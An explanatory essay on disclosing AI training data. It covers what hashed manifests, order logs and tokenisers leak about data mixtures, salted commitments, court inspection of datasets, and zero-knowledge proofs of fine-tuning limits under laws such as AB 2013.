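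The trade secret argument is weak against a summary as general as those OpenAI and Anthropic have posted, but it would be much stronger against a law requiring developers to publish their order logs.

### What an order log reveals without any labels

Removing the source names from an order log doesn't hide the mixture completely. Suppose a developer publishes only the example numbers for each step, with 512 examples per batch, and a competitor counts how often each range of numbers appears:

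| Example numbers | Steps 1 to 100,000 | Steps 100,001 to 110,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First range | 90% | 50% |
| Second range | 10% | 30% |
| Third range | 0% | 20% |

The last 10,000 steps use 5.12 million examples, of which 1.024 million come from the third range. If this range has only 256,000 different numbers, the model trained on each of its examples four times. The competitor has learned that the developer saves a small dataset for the end of the run and repeats it four times, though it doesn't know what the examples are. It has also learned when the mixture changes and by how much. Finding a good schedule may have taken the developer many expensive experiments.

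A developer could hide the ranges by renumbering the examples at random. The numbers would still show which examples were repeated, but not which ones came from the same file.

### Guessing what is behind a hash

Anyone who has a document can hash it and look it up in a plain manifest. In this invented example, a developer publishes a manifest of four shortened digests: 3f1a, 77c0, a92e and d415. A competitor downloads some public pages and hashes them:

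| What the competitor hashes | Digest | In the manifest? |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article on tides | 77c0 | Yes |
| Recipe for lentil soup | 5b08 | No |
| Forum thread on bicycle repair, as downloaded | 1e63 | No |
| Same thread, after a common tool has extracted the text | d415 | Yes |

The competitor has identified half of the dataset. It can also tell from the last two rows which tool the developer used to extract text, because a different tool would probably have produced a different digest. A plain manifest can therefore expose cleaning methods as well as sources. The other two digests may belong to private documents, or to public ones that the competitor hasn't tried.

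The search is quick, since even a collection as large as Olmo 3's pretraining data takes only hours to hash. The competitor could then count the matches from each website to estimate the mixture. Unusual cleaning steps would give the developer some protection until someone guessed them.

Guessing also works on short private text with a predictable format. If a document consists of a known sentence and an unknown ten-digit phone number, there are only 10 billion possibilities. A computer that hashes a billion candidates per second will find the number within ten seconds, so a manifest of plain hashes can expose personal data.

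### Secret salts and keyed hashes

The usual defence is to add a salt before hashing, a random number like the one Xu and colleagues use. If the developer gives the article on tides its own secret 32-byte salt, the article's digest might change from 77c0 to c20b. A competitor with the article would still compute 77c0 and find no match, and there are too many possible salts to try them all. If the developer publishes the salt alongside the digest, it doesn't help, because the competitor can include it in each guess.

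The developer can later prove that the article is in the manifest by revealing the article and its salt, while the other entries stay hidden. Storing a random salt for every document would take as much space as the list of digests, so the developer can instead compute each salt from one 32-byte secret key and the document's number.

A simpler option is a keyed hash, which uses the same secret key for every document. The two methods differ in several ways:

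| | Plain hash | Keyed hash | Separate secret salts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider look up a document alone? | Yes | No | No |
| Do exact copies have the same digest? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the developer open one entry without exposing others? | Yes, but guessing already exposes others | Not by revealing the key | Yes |

Salts are also important for Merkle trees, because each membership proof reveals the digest of a neighbouring document. Without a salt, the recipient could test guesses about that document against its digest. The number of digests in the proof also reveals the dataset's size to within a factor of two, unless the developer pads the tree with dummy entries.

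Choi and colleagues' protocol for verifying training has the same weakness, because it gives the Verifier a digest of every item, and the Verifier could hash public pages and look for matches. Salting the digests would prevent this, but the developer would have to commit to the key for the salts before choosing its data. Otherwise the developer could keep changing the salts until the seed computed from the digests gave a data order it liked.

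The drawback of secrecy is that an author can no longer check the manifest without the developer's help. If the developer denies having used a book, its author can't tell whether any of the salted digests came from it.

A verifiable random function, a keyed hash whose owner can prove that a digest is correct without revealing the key, offers a compromise. An author sends the developer a book, and the developer returns its digest with a proof. If the developer has published the root of a tree sorted by digest, it can prove whether that exact text is in the manifest, though it could have left the book out when it made the manifest.

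### What salts do not hide

Even a perfectly salted manifest can reveal information through its structure:

- **Counts.** The number of entries gives the size of the dataset, which xAI considers a secret. If one file has exactly as many entries as a public collection, the developer probably used that collection.
- **Lengths.** An order log may record where each document starts and ends. Suppose no document length is shared by more than one document in a thousand. The chance that five documents in a row have the same lengths as five in a public collection is then at most one in 10¹⁵, if lengths are independent. A match would almost certainly identify the collection.
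- **Timing.** If the developer publishes a digest after each step, outsiders can see how fast the run is going and when it stops.
- **Labels.** File names and licence tags may name the source outright.

The developer can avoid most of these leaks by publishing only the root of a salted tree. It could also publish the digest of each complete batch. A competitor would find it very hard to guess a batch from its digest, because it would need all of the text in the right order. However, the number of digests would show how many steps the run took, and if the data were public, a competitor could try common seeds until it reproduced the batches.

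Membership filters, such as the Bloom filters in *Data Portraits*, have the same weakness as plain hashes. A competitor can check 1,000 random passages from each public collection against the filter. If 92% of the passages from an encyclopedia match but almost none from a news archive do, the developer probably used the encyclopedia and not the archive. The filter's size also reveals roughly how much text it covers.

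A developer could keep the filter private and answer only a limited number of queries, but 1,000 answers are enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, what share of a collection the developer used. Limiting queries therefore protects individual documents better than it protects the mixture.

### What a tokeniser already reveals

Some information about data mixtures is already public because many developers publish their tokenisers. The most common kind uses byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into one token, and repeats this thousands of times. The order of the merges shows which pairs were most frequent.

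In an invented example, the sample contains only English and computer code, and *p* is the share of English. The pair "th" makes up 30 of every 1,000 pairs in English and 6 in code. For "an", the figures are 15 and 5. The pair ");" never appears in English but makes up 20 of every 1,000 pairs in code. Suppose the tokeniser merged "th" first, then ");", then "an":

```
"th" before ");":   30p + 6(1 − p) ≥ 20(1 − p),   so p ≥ 32%
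");" before "an":   20(1 − p) ≥ 15p + 5(1 − p),   so p ≤ 50%
```

Two comparisons have narrowed the share of English to between 32% and 50%. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used thousands of comparisons like these in *Data Mixture Inference* to find the mixture that best fits the whole list. They first tested the method on tokenisers they had trained on known mixtures. Typical errors were far below one percentage point for natural and programming languages, and about one point for different sources of English text.

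They then applied it to commercial tokenisers, estimating that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokeniser was in languages other than English and that about 60% of the data for the tokenisers of GPT-3.5 and Claude was code. Tong and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* that a tokeniser can also give evidence of whether a particular dataset was in its training data.

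These results describe the text used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the text used to train the model. For example, Meta built Llama 3's tokeniser by extending one from OpenAI. The method also needs sample text for each category and can't show whether text was repeated or the mixture changed during the run. It weakens the case for keeping broad proportions, such as the share of code, secret, but not the case for protecting a detailed schedule.

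### Inspection in a closed room

Courts can already examine secret training data without publishing it. In September 2024, the court in Tremblay v. OpenAI, a copyright case brought by authors, approved rules that let the authors' representatives inspect OpenAI's data on a secured computer without an internet connection. xAI cites this order as evidence that dataset information is a trade secret. But the order protects the data itself, so it doesn't show that a general description of the sources needs the same protection.

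In its copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times searched the training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. The newspaper's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original folder structure or file names, so the lawyers couldn't use it to show where the copied articles had gone. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested.

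Inspection lets experts search for altered copies, which hashes would miss. But it is slow and normally available only to people who are already suing. The inspectors also can't easily tell whether the developer has provided everything. In another copyright case, Meta said it had trained on only nine issues of the plaintiffs' magazines from a 17-year period. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge called this "rather fanciful".

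A commitment would make inspection more reliable. If the developer had published the root of a salted hash tree when it released the model, inspectors could recompute the root from the files in the room. A missing or altered file would change the root, so the developer couldn't secretly remove or alter files after a lawsuit began.

### Opening a commitment on demand

A developer that has published a root can also reveal single documents when a court or regulator asks. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose disclosing the order of one source, which could work the same way.

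Many such disclosures would gradually reveal the mixture. If an auditor opens 10,000 random entries and sees their source labels, their estimate for a source that makes up 5% of the entries will usually be within about 0.4 percentage points of the true share. For Olmo 3, a sample of that size would expose less than 0.0003% of the 3.87 billion documents but still reveal the main proportions quite accurately. The auditor should therefore be bound to secrecy, or the developer should prove a fact about the mixture without opening any entries.

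### Proving that a mixture met a limit

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that hidden data satisfies a stated rule, without revealing anything else about the data. The rule might be that a fine-tuning run used at most 600 medical examples. The developer first commits to the examples and their category labels. For each example used in the run, the proof shows that the example is in the committed set and adds one to its category's counter. It then shows that no counter exceeds its limit. The checker doesn't learn whether the run used 12 medical examples or all 600.

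Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, combine this with a proof that the developer carried out each training step correctly. To reduce computation, they freeze the original model and train only small added matrices. In the basic setup, on a server with two to four graphics processors, each step's proof took 16.8 seconds, or about 17.9 seconds when it also hid which examples the step used. Doubling the size of the added matrices increased the 16.8-second time to 31.2 seconds.

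The final proof took up 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 0.18 seconds. The arithmetic needed for the proof raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%.

At 17.9 seconds per step, one pass over the paper's 200,000 English examples in batches of 64 would take about 15.5 hours to prove. But Akgül and colleagues describe a pass as having 10,000 steps, which doesn't match that dataset and batch size. Their description of the experimental setup doesn't include the model's name or size, so the timings are only a rough guide to how long proofs would take for other models.

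Proving a pretraining run would take far longer. At 16.8 seconds each, the 1.4 million steps of the Olmo 3 7B run would take 272 days to prove on one such server. The actual time would be much longer, because each Olmo step processes 32 times as many tokens and updates every weight.

The proof also depends on the developer labelling the data honestly. If the developer labels a medical record as "general" before making the commitment, the record counts towards the wrong limit and the proof still passes. An independent organisation could check and sign the labels, but it would have to see the data.

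*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses this kind of signature to link a model to an approved dataset rather than to prove a limit on the mixture. An authority, such as a hospital regulator, signs a description of the dataset. The provider then proves that it holds a valid signature, that it correctly calculated how the weights changed from the original model, and that it combined those changes with values derived from the signed description. It also links the proof to a particular question and answer.

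The test model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. On a laptop, a proof covering 32 layers took 1.45 seconds to make and 1.06 seconds to check. The paper gives the same timings for a different test, with up to three datasets and eight layers, so at least one set of figures may be wrong.

The method is fast because it doesn't prove the training steps. As described, it would not stop a provider from obtaining a signature for one dataset, training on another, and performing the same calculations on the resulting weights. Namazi and colleagues claim a statistical guarantee that the model was trained on the approved data, but their formal proof of soundness covers forged signatures and incorrect calculations, not this substitution. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* addresses the problem by proving the training updates, which is why it requires so much more computation.

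### Does secrecy justify keeping no shareable record?

The strongest reasons for secrecy apply to detailed records. A competitor could copy a data mixture that took months of experiments to find. A list of web addresses could help attackers choose which expired domains to buy, as Carlini and colleagues showed with LAION's collections. Developers also have a less respectable motive, since a searchable record could help copyright holders sue them.

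Supporters of disclosure argue that the public can't judge a model without knowing something about its data. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the research and advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), gives the example of text that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The group says that removing such text is probably the best safeguard, and that without data transparency, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it. The summaries required by AB 2013 would provide only weak evidence of removal, because a developer can describe its filtering without showing that it worked. An inspector with access to the data could search for what the filter missed.

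These arguments concern who should see the record, not whether the developer should keep one. A private order log reveals nothing to competitors, and trade secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The developer can publish a salted root and still decide later whether to open an entry, unless a court orders it to. By publishing the root, the developer mainly gives up the ability to change its account of the data unnoticed.

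Lawmakers can also make disclosure less risky. Sokhansanj points out that SB 53, another California AI law, lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. AB 2013 has no such provision. A law could let a developer keep its detailed mixture private but require it to publish a commitment and show the records to an inspector bound by confidentiality. Competitors would then learn little more than they do now, and a developer that lost its records could not use trade secrecy as an excuse for failing to produce them.
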